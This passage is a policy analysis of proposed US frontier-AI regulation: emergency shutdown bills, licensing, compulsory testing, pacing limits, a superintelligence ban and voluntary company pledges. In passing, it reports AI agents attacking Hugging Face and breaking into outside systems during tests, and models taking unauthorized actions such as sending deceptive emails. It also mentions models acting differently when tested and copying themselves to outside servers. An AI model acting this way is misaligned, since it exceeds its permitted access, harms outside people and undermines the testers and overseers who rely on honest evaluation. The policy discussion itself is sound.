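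Cimino also wrote that the draft would leave export controls in place. If so, Commerce could use them again as it did in June to restrict Fable. Officials who found the new court process too demanding could send another confidential letter instead. To replace improvised shutdowns with a fair procedure, a bill would need to stop Commerce from using export controls to bypass that procedure, while leaving them available for actual exports such as model weights.

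### Acting early without inviting abuse

The two proposals and the FRONTIER Act's emergency order strike very different balances between speed and restraint.

| | Trigger | Decision-maker | Standard of proof | Time limit | Appeal | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident has occurred; most kinds need no harm | Secretary of Homeland Security | None stated | None | Reconsideration within 48 hours; appeals court within 60 days | $20 million a day |
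| Draft AEGIS Act | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from one of three causes | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Detailed finding that no alternative would work, with no deference to Commerce | None in published summaries | Ordinary appeal from a district court | Contempt of court; no separate fine in published summaries |
| FRONTIER Act | "Present or impending" catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary | Preliminary determination, then adequate evidence at a hearing | 45 days, then renewable 90-day orders | Hearing at Commerce, then district court after a final order | $10 million a day; up to ten years in prison for wilful breach |

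The worry about political abuse rests on recent events. On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. Anthropic had wanted to restrict the Pentagon's use of Claude for autonomous lethal warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. A federal judge blocked the designation and the order to agencies later in March, finding them likely unlawful, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). After the government submitted its justification, the US District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), "The record is slim." A parallel case in the federal appeals court in Washington was still open in November.

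This does not prove that officials restricted Fable in June to punish Anthropic. The reported warning from Amazon points to a real, if possibly exaggerated, security concern. But the government had acted against Anthropic twice in four months and explained itself poorly both times. A statute that let an official halt a model on little evidence and with no time limit would make it easier to threaten a company that criticised the president or competed with one of his allies. The threat alone might be enough to make a company comply, because few would want to challenge a halt in court while their main product was switched off.

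A strict trigger can also delay a shutdown until it is too late, especially if it requires an "imminent" disaster. Someone planning a biological attack might use a model's help months before releasing anything, and a court might decide that the attack was not yet imminent. By the time it was, shutting down the model would achieve little, because the attacker would already have the instructions. The same is true once a model has copied itself to outside servers. The trigger should therefore depend on how soon the chance to prevent the harm will disappear, even if the harm is still some way off.

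The right amount of evidence also depends on how long a suspension lasts. In a hypothetical case where switching off a model costs its developer and customers $50 million a day, a ten-day suspension would cost $500 million, which would be worth paying to remove a 2.5 percent chance of a $20 billion disaster. A hundred-day suspension would cost $5 billion and require a 25 percent chance. Both thresholds are below the usual civil standard, which requires a claim to be more likely true than not, so that standard would block some suspensions that were well worth their cost.

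A dishonest official can easily claim a 2.5 percent chance of disaster. A short first order that a judge could review within days would be a better safeguard against this than a very high threshold for issuing one. Officials could act on modest evidence, but would have to give written reasons and prove much more to keep the model offline. They also could not renew the order on the same evidence. The FRONTIER Act already requires more proof as time passes, but its first order lasts 45 days, which is too long for this purpose. The entire June suspension would have fit within that period, and could have ended before the Commerce Secretary had to decide anything at a hearing. California's recommended power would let a company ask a court for relief immediately.

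Officials should also have to explain why they are halting one model while leaving others with the same dangerous ability available. They would sometimes have a good reason, such as the model's weaker safeguards or evidence that attackers were already using it. In June, Commerce would have had to answer Anthropic's claim about GPT-5.5.

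## Permission before training or release: licensing, limits and bans

An emergency order works only after officials have noticed a danger, and by then many people may be using the model. Under licensing, a developer may not train or release a model until a public authority agrees. No American law requires such approval for frontier models. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed a milder requirement that developers take part in federal testing before they deploy a model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the government to be able to block training as well as release. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause the most advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligent AI.

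### How a licence works

The usual model is drug approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company first tests a compound in the laboratory and on animals. Before giving it to people, the company files its results and a trial plan with the FDA and waits 30 days. The trial may then begin unless the agency puts it on hold. If trials on growing numbers of people go well, the company applies to sell the drug. It may not sell the drug until the FDA has approved it for a particular use. Afterwards the company must report side effects, and the FDA can withdraw its approval.

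A company can start a clinical trial of a new drug if the FDA does not respond to its application, but it cannot sell the drug until the FDA approves it. A licensing law for AI would also have to decide, for each stage such as training or release, whether a developer may proceed if the regulator does not respond.

Before training, a developer might tell the regulator how much computing power it planned to use, what abilities it expected the model to have and how it would protect the weights. Training could start after a fixed wait unless the regulator objected. The developer would test the model at intervals during training and stop if the model passed an agreed danger level. After training, it would apply for a licence to release the model, and government or independent testers would repeat the most important tests. The regulator could refuse, approve, or approve with conditions, such as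 limiting access to vetted customers. It could revoke the licence if the model later proved more dangerous than the tests had suggested.

The comparison with drugs fails in three ways. The FDA approves a drug for a stated condition, but a frontier model has no single use. A drug also stays the same after approval, while developers keep retraining their models and connecting them to new tools, so a regulator would have to decide which changes needed a new licence. Finally, a drug in storage harms nobody, but AI models can cause harm during testing, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face from inside a test environment.

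Tests also provide weaker statistical assurance for AI models than for drugs. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, doctors can be about 95 percent confident that it affects fewer than one in 1,000 similar patients. An AI developer can easily run 3,000 tests, but attackers will look for whatever the tests left out, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. AI models also need a far lower failure rate, because a model that fails dangerously once in a million requests will fail about a thousand times in a billion.

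In May 2026, the White House talked about reviewing models before release, but the executive order Trump signed in June was much weaker. According to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the order created a voluntary process for developers to share frontier models with the government before release. A company that declines to take part can still release its model.

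### The case for asking first

Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues made an early case for licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that frontier models are hard to regulate for three reasons: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, nobody can reliably stop people from misusing a released model, and its abilities spread quickly as others copy or steal it. All three make mistakes hard to reverse after release. For example, fining a company for publishing a dangerous model's weights would not remove the copies others had already downloaded.

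"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety", a 2023 paper, called for safety standards, for registration and reporting so that regulators could see what companies were building, and for a way to enforce the standards, such as licensing. It argued that licensing might be excessive for the systems of 2023 but could become justified, as it is in other high-risk industries, if models began to pose severe risks to public safety. Several of the researchers who wrote it worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so people in the industry were discussing licences for their own companies more than a year before the SB 1047 veto.

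Amodei made a similar comparison in June 2026 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposing testing modeled on aviation's, with the government able to block or reverse a release. Supporters of licensing think a company should not make the final decision about a risk that falls mostly on other people. The state laws in force or about to take effect leave that decision to the company.

### Compulsory testing at the Energy Department

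Senators Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. The bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The department has long experience of classified work because it runs the national laboratories that maintain American nuclear weapons.

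Developers would have to take part in the programme and, on request, hand over whatever was needed for it, which could include a model's code, training data, weights, and details of its architecture and training. No state law requires anything close to this. With the weights, government testers could remove a model's safeguards and see what it can do without them, which they may not be able to do through a company's ordinary interface. The government would also hold copies of some of the industry's most valuable files, and the bill contains few requirements for protecting them.

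The programme would test for "adverse AI incidents", including loss of control, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary, threats to critical infrastructure and models that deceive their operators. It would attack each model's safeguards with methods at least as good as those expected from real users who try to break them. The incidents also include significant erosion of civil liberties, competition and healthy labour markets, which no laboratory test of a single model can measure.

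A developer that did not take part, or did not supply what the department had requested, could not deploy a model. The fine for breaking either rule would be at least $1 million a day, and the bill sets no maximum.

But the bill has no pass mark, so a developer that had cooperated could release a model that did badly on every test. The bill does not even require the tests to be finished before release. It is therefore much weaker than a licence, although Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) called it a "de facto" regulatory scheme because of the compulsory disclosure and the fines. The same review noted that the bill provides no new money.

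The sponsors say they want to gather evidence for a permanent system. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to send Congress a plan for federal oversight, with recommendations on standards, certification and licensing, and update it every year. It would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

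Under this sequence, the government would build and try the tests before anyone had to pass them, which addresses the complaint that licensing depends on tests nobody yet trusts. Until then, however, a developer could still sell a model that had been found to be dangerous. A modest amendment would let the department delay a release for a few weeks when a test produced an alarming result.

The bill also has no revenue threshold, and it covers anyone who "substantially modifies" a large model. A university laboratory that retrained a big open-weight model and put it online could face the same minimum fine as OpenAI. The senators would do better to limit the fine or the duty for small organizations.

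In June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 2938* showed no action on the bill since it was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. The contents list of a draft AI bill from Senator Blackburn's office also includes an advanced AI evaluation programme and an obligation to participate.

### Amodei's outline of November 2026

AI company employees raised the question of pace in a July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that safety work needed time to keep up. He followed with an outline for legislation on 30 November.

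In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or outside testers they licensed, would test the models. Evaluators embedded in each company would check its safety practices. A waiting period would limit how quickly a new model could help build its successor. Developers would need better safety measures as their models became more capable.

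Under Amodei's proposal, the government could block a release, a training run or internal use that presented an unacceptable risk to the public. He wanted officials to follow a "well-defined administrative process" so that they could not make arbitrary or secret decisions. Many people saw Commerce's suspension of Fable 5 in June as that kind of decision. The proposal goes further than Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act, under which only a judge could suspend a model. But developers would not need the government's approval in advance, so training would presumably go ahead if the agency were slow or short of staff.

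The outline and the AEGIS draft also differ on state law. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei as saying a federal bill should be mainly a floor. Amodei also wrote that complying with the law should not protect a company from lawsuits.

The most original part is a waiting period. For an initial 60 to 90 days after finishing a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to improve the abilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports an exemption for safety work.

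The purpose is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which Amodei says is beyond current models but may be possible soon. A waiting period gives people time to study a model before it changes the next one. Unlike California's proposed cap, it doesn't require officials to decide how much automation is too much.

Enforcing the rule would be harder than counting days. A company could release a series of small upgrades and claim that none was "significantly" more capable than the last. The safety exemption could also become a loophole, since making a model follow instructions more reliably often makes it more useful. Inspectors would need records of which models the company had used on which projects.

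The delay might also be short. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development and favours a much slower pace, estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). These are median results with wide uncertainty, and they generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

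Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. On the same model, maintaining this wait would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks. Anthropic's other step, a six-week postponement of the first stage of training for its next model, would gain only two or three days, though Lifland thought that figure slightly too low. The exact numbers deserve little trust, but the comparison makes sense because delaying one training run leaves the researchers and their AI tools free to work on everything else.

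For the broader limit on pace, Amodei proposed that an agency such as the Commerce Department's CAISI set capability thresholds that no developer could pass without matching improvements in safety and security. He gave no figures. A few hours later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a similar idea, writing that progress past each threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place" (Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*). That wording puts the burden of proof on the developer, as a true licence would.

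Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies devote to AI research. An inspector can measure computing power more easily than danger, so a cap would be harder to dispute. But it would also slow harmless research, and companies would get around part of it by finding more efficient methods. Capability thresholds are better targeted, but they can work only as well as the tests used to apply them.

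### A ban on superintelligence

Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Their press release, reproduced in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules and a process for reviewing models. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment.

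Individuals who broke the rules or tried to get around them could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution and loss of charter. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, since creditors or former staff might still hold a dissolved company's model.

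With penalties like these, the definition has to be precise. The press release defines an AI as superintelligent if it exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or if it is capable enough to destroy or disempower humanity. MeriTalk, citing a summary of the bill, describes a system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. A prosecutor could argue that the leading models of 2026 already match most people at a broad range of mental tasks, but it would be much harder to argue that they exceed human ability in most domains. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill defines the term more narrowly, requiring long-term autonomy, human-level performance and a potential to escape human control all at once.

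Even with a clear definition, a developer might commit the crime before knowing it, because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. Courts could require proof that the developer knew or intended what it was building, but that would give companies a reason not to find out. The pause and the review process avoid much of this difficulty because they apply before anyone knows how the model will turn out. In practice, regulation would rely mainly on them, while the ban would set out what the department may never approve.

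The pause's own weakness is that it would end only when the new department was ready. A president who disliked AI could prolong it by leaving the department's jobs unfilled, and one who liked AI could end it quickly with lenient rules. Setting a deadline for the department, with default rules if it was late, would reduce both temptations.

The sponsors compare the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison is fairly apt for training, which needs huge numbers of specialised chips and data centres that are hard to hide. It fails once training is over, because a model is a file that people can copy in secret. Training a model to a given level of ability will also take less computing power as methods improve, so a ban would become harder to enforce every year.

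Some current employees of AI companies support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Casar responded to Amodei's November essay by saying "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

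The bill had little chance in the Republican Congress, and the Democratic victories in November do not remove the main obstacle, President Trump. The day before Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, he told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

### Who would control the regulator

The oldest objection to licensing is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the agency meant to supervise it. After Amodei's September essay, Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race he wanted to slow. Anthropic has since sold $81 billion of shares to the public. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, feared that regulating companies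 with "armies of lawyers" would let them write the rules and shut others out.

Amodei answers that his rules would apply only to frontier companies. They would spare a video start-up, but a new laboratory trying to catch up with Anthropic would have to pay for assessments and testers before it had much revenue. Anderljung and colleagues also recognised the danger of capture in 2023. But a capability threshold would bind the leading company first, and its rivals could use the delay to close the gap. An incumbent that only wanted to protect its position might therefore prefer expensive paperwork to a limit on its best model.

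Le Pogam also complained that Amodei ignored the officials who would hold the power to stop AI. The complaint is unfair, because the outline asks for a defined procedure, but the worry is sound. The Trump administration's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 suggests that political control of a licensing office could be at least as dangerous as industry control. A company waiting for permission is in a weaker position than one already selling a product, because officials can hurt it by doing nothing. Firm deadlines, published reasons and quick appeals would help against both political and industry control.

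### A new agency with unreliable tests

A licensing agency would need people who can find hidden abilities in the most advanced models, and AI companies pay those people far more than the government does. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require a working programme within 90 days without new money, which is unrealistic unless Congress adds funds separately. Fees could fund a better programme. Drug companies already cover a large part of the cost of FDA reviews through fees, which they owe whatever the agency decides. Amodei's licensed outside testers would also help, but evaluators would again depend on the companies they assess.

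Money alone won't make the tests reliable. Suppose that five of the next 100 models are dangerous, and that a test catches 80 percent of dangerous models but wrongly flags 10 percent of safe ones. The regulator would stop four dangerous models, miss one, and hold back nine or ten safe ones, so most of the models it blocked would be safe. That might still be justified if a single dangerous model could kill thousands of people, but the companies whose safe models were blocked would have a fair complaint. A second, more thorough test for flagged models would shorten many of the mistaken delays.

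When the evidence is this uncertain, the burden of proof often decides the case. It may never be possible to prove either that a model is safe, if the burden is on the developer, or that it is dangerous, if the burden is on the government. Lifland thinks disputed judgments are unavoidable given the state of the science, but prefers that the government make them, because companies cannot be trusted to weigh the public's interest against their own.

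His reply is a good one, since the tests are unreliable with or without licensing, and companies already use them to decide whether to release a model. A licence would change who gets the benefit of the doubt when the results are unclear. A regulator could also avoid an all-or-nothing decision by first allowing a closely monitored release to a few customers, then widening access if nothing went wrong.

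thezvi worries more about deliberate gaming. He supports compulsory risk assessments but doubts that anyone could write the requirement so that an unwilling company couldn't satisfy it with empty paperwork. As a warning, he points to Anthropic's separate compliance framework for SB 53. Independent testing is a partial remedy, since a company can write a misleading report more easily than it can hide an ability from testers who have the weights.

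### Models that stay inside the company

Rules that apply only at release don't cover the growing risk from models that developers use internally. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill defines "deploy" as giving access to a model outside the developer's custody. A company could therefore use a powerful model for its own research without triggering the ban on deployment, though it would still have to join the programme and answer requests for information.

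Such internal use matters more as AI does more of the work of building AI. METR, a non-profit evaluator, estimated in November that the rate at which Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks had about doubled in a year, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR's researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI. A strict licence that covers only release could make the problem of internal use worse, because a company waiting for approval could keep using its unreleased model to build a better one.

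Amodei's outline and the Sanders–Casar bill avoid this gap because both cover development, but they would need far more intrusive supervision. A product launch is public, whereas an agency would need access to computing records and staff to know what a company was doing with a model in-house.

### Foreign competition

A licensing requirement slows only the developers that the government can regulate. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If the AI Futures Project is right that his waiting period would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, it would use up between a sixth and a third of that lead. The United States could probably stay ahead after one such delay, but not after a pause of several years unless China slowed down too.

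Amodei would combine domestic limits with stricter controls on chip exports and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres. He also wants auditors to use simulated attacks to test how well companies protect their model weights. These tests weaken the objection considerably, because a thief who copied the weights could erase months of American lead in a day. A licensing system that made security a condition of training might slow American developers somewhat and still leave the country further ahead.

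Lifland draws a different conclusion from the same short lead. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than any American lead could last, so the government should pause AI research and seek an agreement with China. If China refused, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race. The Sanders–Casar bill would also make an international ban the aim of American policy. Without such an agreement, the department could close every superintelligence project in the United States but would have no authority over projects in China.

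## Voluntary commitments and government testing by agreement

AI companies began making safety promises to the federal government in 2023, two years before SB 53 became law. Nobody can fine a company for breaking such a promise unless the promise is also part of a safety framework that state law makes enforceable. Companies have kept some of their promises anyway, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work without a legal order.

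### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to search their own models for dangerous behaviour, share information about risks, protect model weights and report publicly on what their models could do. The July text covered only models more powerful than any then available, so it did not apply to a new model that merely matched the best of them.

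*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments, using what each company had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, Apple lowest with 13 percent, and the average was 53 percent. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

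A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company could score zero without breaking a promise. The companies had not agreed to publish most of this information, and they have good reasons not to disclose how they guard their model weights. Some of them hardly develop models at all. The scores better support the researchers' criticism of how the pledges were designed. The White House had set up no way to monitor compliance, so two years later outsiders still could not tell what most companies had done, or whether they would have done it without the pledges.

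At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made a much stronger promise. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), 20 companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also agreed to publish safety frameworks, but eight of the 20 had not done so.

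The frameworks that companies did publish were mostly vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so much of the gap did not depend on new science, though low scores are natural in a young field. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. This considerably weakens the Seoul promise, because a company that has never defined an intolerable risk can easily decide that its latest model does not pose one.

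The most recent comparison, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), is less encouraging still. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026, and Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold.

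The grades should be read with some caution. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk, that several reviewers share its concerns, and that four of the nine companies did not answer its survey. But anyone can check the finding about pauses by comparing successive versions of the companies' policies.

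### How Anthropic changed its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which were increasingly strict sets of safeguards. If a model became capable enough to help make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to protect it better against misuse and theft. Under the first version, Anthropic might have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The October 2024 version kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

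Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that general commitment and separated the measures Anthropic would take whatever its rivals did from the stricter ones it recommended for the whole industry. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July update, the company still promises to delay development or deployment in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. This is roughly a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or one that signals a doubling in the pace of AI progress.

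- Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, has contained the risk. It will delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs.

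If Anthropic built a highly capable model and could not show that it was safe, and a less careful rival was likely to have one two months later, neither promise would apply. An April update to the policy made clear that Anthropic could still choose to pause, but it would have no commitment to do so in the kind of race where the temptation to continue is strongest.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its tests had been less decisive than it had hoped. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not established that the risk was high either. The federal government had also done little about AI safety, and one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for future models alone. A report by the think tank RAND described security against the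 most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

The main reason was competition. Anthropic argued that if a careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The argument has some force, because pausing one company's model does not make another's safer. But it suits Anthropic's commercial interests, and any leading developer could make the same argument. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it described had not yet arisen.

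A simplified example shows the problem. Two laboratories are each considering a three-month pause. If only one pauses, it loses $6 billion of sales to the other, and the danger remains because the other carries on. If both pause, each loses $1 billion in sales but avoids $3 billion of expected harm, so each is $2 billion better off. But once one has paused, the other can gain $6 billion by breaking the agreement.

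A company's promise to pause if its rival does can solve this problem only if each can see what the other is doing. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it will often lack the information to know whether its conditions have been met. If every laboratory made the same promise, all of them could continue development while truthfully saying they had no proof that their rivals had met the conditions.

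People still disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, points out that the policy had always allowed revisions, particularly if other developers did not make similar commitments. In a comment on the LessWrong copy, a critic replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Both accounts may be accurate. Staff seem to have described the policy as much more binding than its text was, and outsiders who trusted Anthropic on that basis have a fair complaint.

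The new version did improve outside scrutiny. Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and outside experts must review the report in some circumstances. About once a year, a third party will also check whether the company followed the policy's main procedures. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and admitted that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had left basic techniques out of some tests. That was commendably open, but outsiders could not know whether it had disclosed every lapse.

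### Tests that companies agree to

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, can examine an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their major new models before and after release. According to National Law Review, it was making more such agreements in 2026 for unclassified tests of risks in cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

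In late 2024 the office and its British counterpart published joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In 2025 it published an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, whose weights anyone can download. But an agreement to test a model does not by itself entitle the public to see the results, and CAISI cannot block a release, however bad the results are.

The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, can restrict models in some cases, and in June it used export controls to restrict Anthropic's. A company that reveals a weakness to CAISI is therefore revealing it to a department that might cut off its customers. That gives the company a reason to fix the problem quickly, but also to share less. A written rule about when CAISI may pass its findings to the rest of the department would make it safer for companies to cooperate.

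Government tests can also cause harm. In July 2026, during cybersecurity tests at Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, such as sending deceptive emails. The institute had given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards. Testers need to see what a model can do without its safeguards, but they need a test environment as secure as the one they would expect from a developer.

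### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump changed the system at the start of June 2026 with an executive order, Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security (Khan, 2026). The order set up voluntary reviews of models before release. It put the director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, in charge of deciding which models the order covers, and it allowed the benchmarks for that decision to be classified.

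Officials presented the resulting framework to leading AI companies on 4 August but did not publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes the framework's main terms, drawing on other reports and people familiar with the discussions. Developers can submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days before release, and officials from several agencies will review it. The framework covers closed models with leading capabilities that present national security risks, but it reportedly does not define those terms clearly.

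Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because developers could train their models to pass if the government published its test questions. But the government can tell a company whether its model is covered without revealing the questions, and the public needs to know at least which kinds of models the government reviews. Lori Trahan, co-author of the FRONTIER Act, objected that AI oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

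The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models. This is backwards for safety, because a review before release is most valuable when the developer cannot withdraw the model afterwards. Chinese developers would probably not submit their models anyway, but American developers might.

Another reported term would restrict the use of new models inside the company. During the 30-day review, the government would hold the model in a secure environment, log all access and limit use by the company's own employees. The developer would therefore have less opportunity to use the model in its own research. This would also make taking part less attractive, and a company under pressure from a rival could decline.

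The framework is legally voluntary, so Adam Thierer of R Street goes too far in calling it a "de facto licensing regime". It may feel less voluntary, though, to a company that remembers how the government treated Anthropic in June.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had both made the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

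The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the one-page text. Each company promises four layers of control:

- Internal controls must monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, meaning whether it behaves as intended, during training and deployment. The companies must also ensure that their models do not hack into other systems.
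- An internal team must check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator must assess the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board must receive the reports and make sure that the company acts on them.

The Accord places no new legal requirements on the companies (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), although Trump called it "morally binding". The text says only that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the government does not appoint the auditors or prescribe a testing method. The companies are to meet regularly to develop standards themselves.

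The promise of an outside auditor is the most useful part of the Accord, because no state will require one until 2028. But Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord does not define who is qualified or what makes an auditor independent. A company could hire the firm that designed its safety controls to review them, or ask the auditor to look only at the parts that work well. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter requirements, but her objection is sound. Illinois's audit rules already address part of it.

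The board committee has a similar weakness. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who try to delay a product. The auditor's report goes to this committee, and none of the four layers gives a copy to the government or the public. The committee could ignore a worrying report without any outsider finding out.

By early December, no audit report or common standard under the Accord appeared to be public. On 4 October Trump announced an interagency Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the force is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, which would be around 1 February 2027.

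### Evaluators inside the companies

In his September essay, two weeks before the Accord, Amodei had made a more ambitious promise that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, without waiting for its rivals to do the same. The news agency ANI reported that month that Sam Altman had pledged to match this at OpenAI.

An evaluator who works inside a company can see much more than one who arrives shortly before a release. By watching training and internal use, the evaluator might notice agents escaping from a test environment in time to stop them. The evaluator could also tell other companies whether a laboratory had really paused, which they need to know if their own promises depend on it.

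Embedded evaluators may come to depend on their hosts for access and information, and may find it hard to criticise people they work with every day. A useful pledge would state who chooses and pays the evaluators, what they may see, and whether they can warn the government or the public without the company's permission. Neither company appeared to have published an embedded evaluator's report by early December, so it is too soon to say that either has fulfilled its pledge.

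### Pauses without a legal order

Companies have stopped work voluntarily when something went wrong. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run of that type until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reported that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

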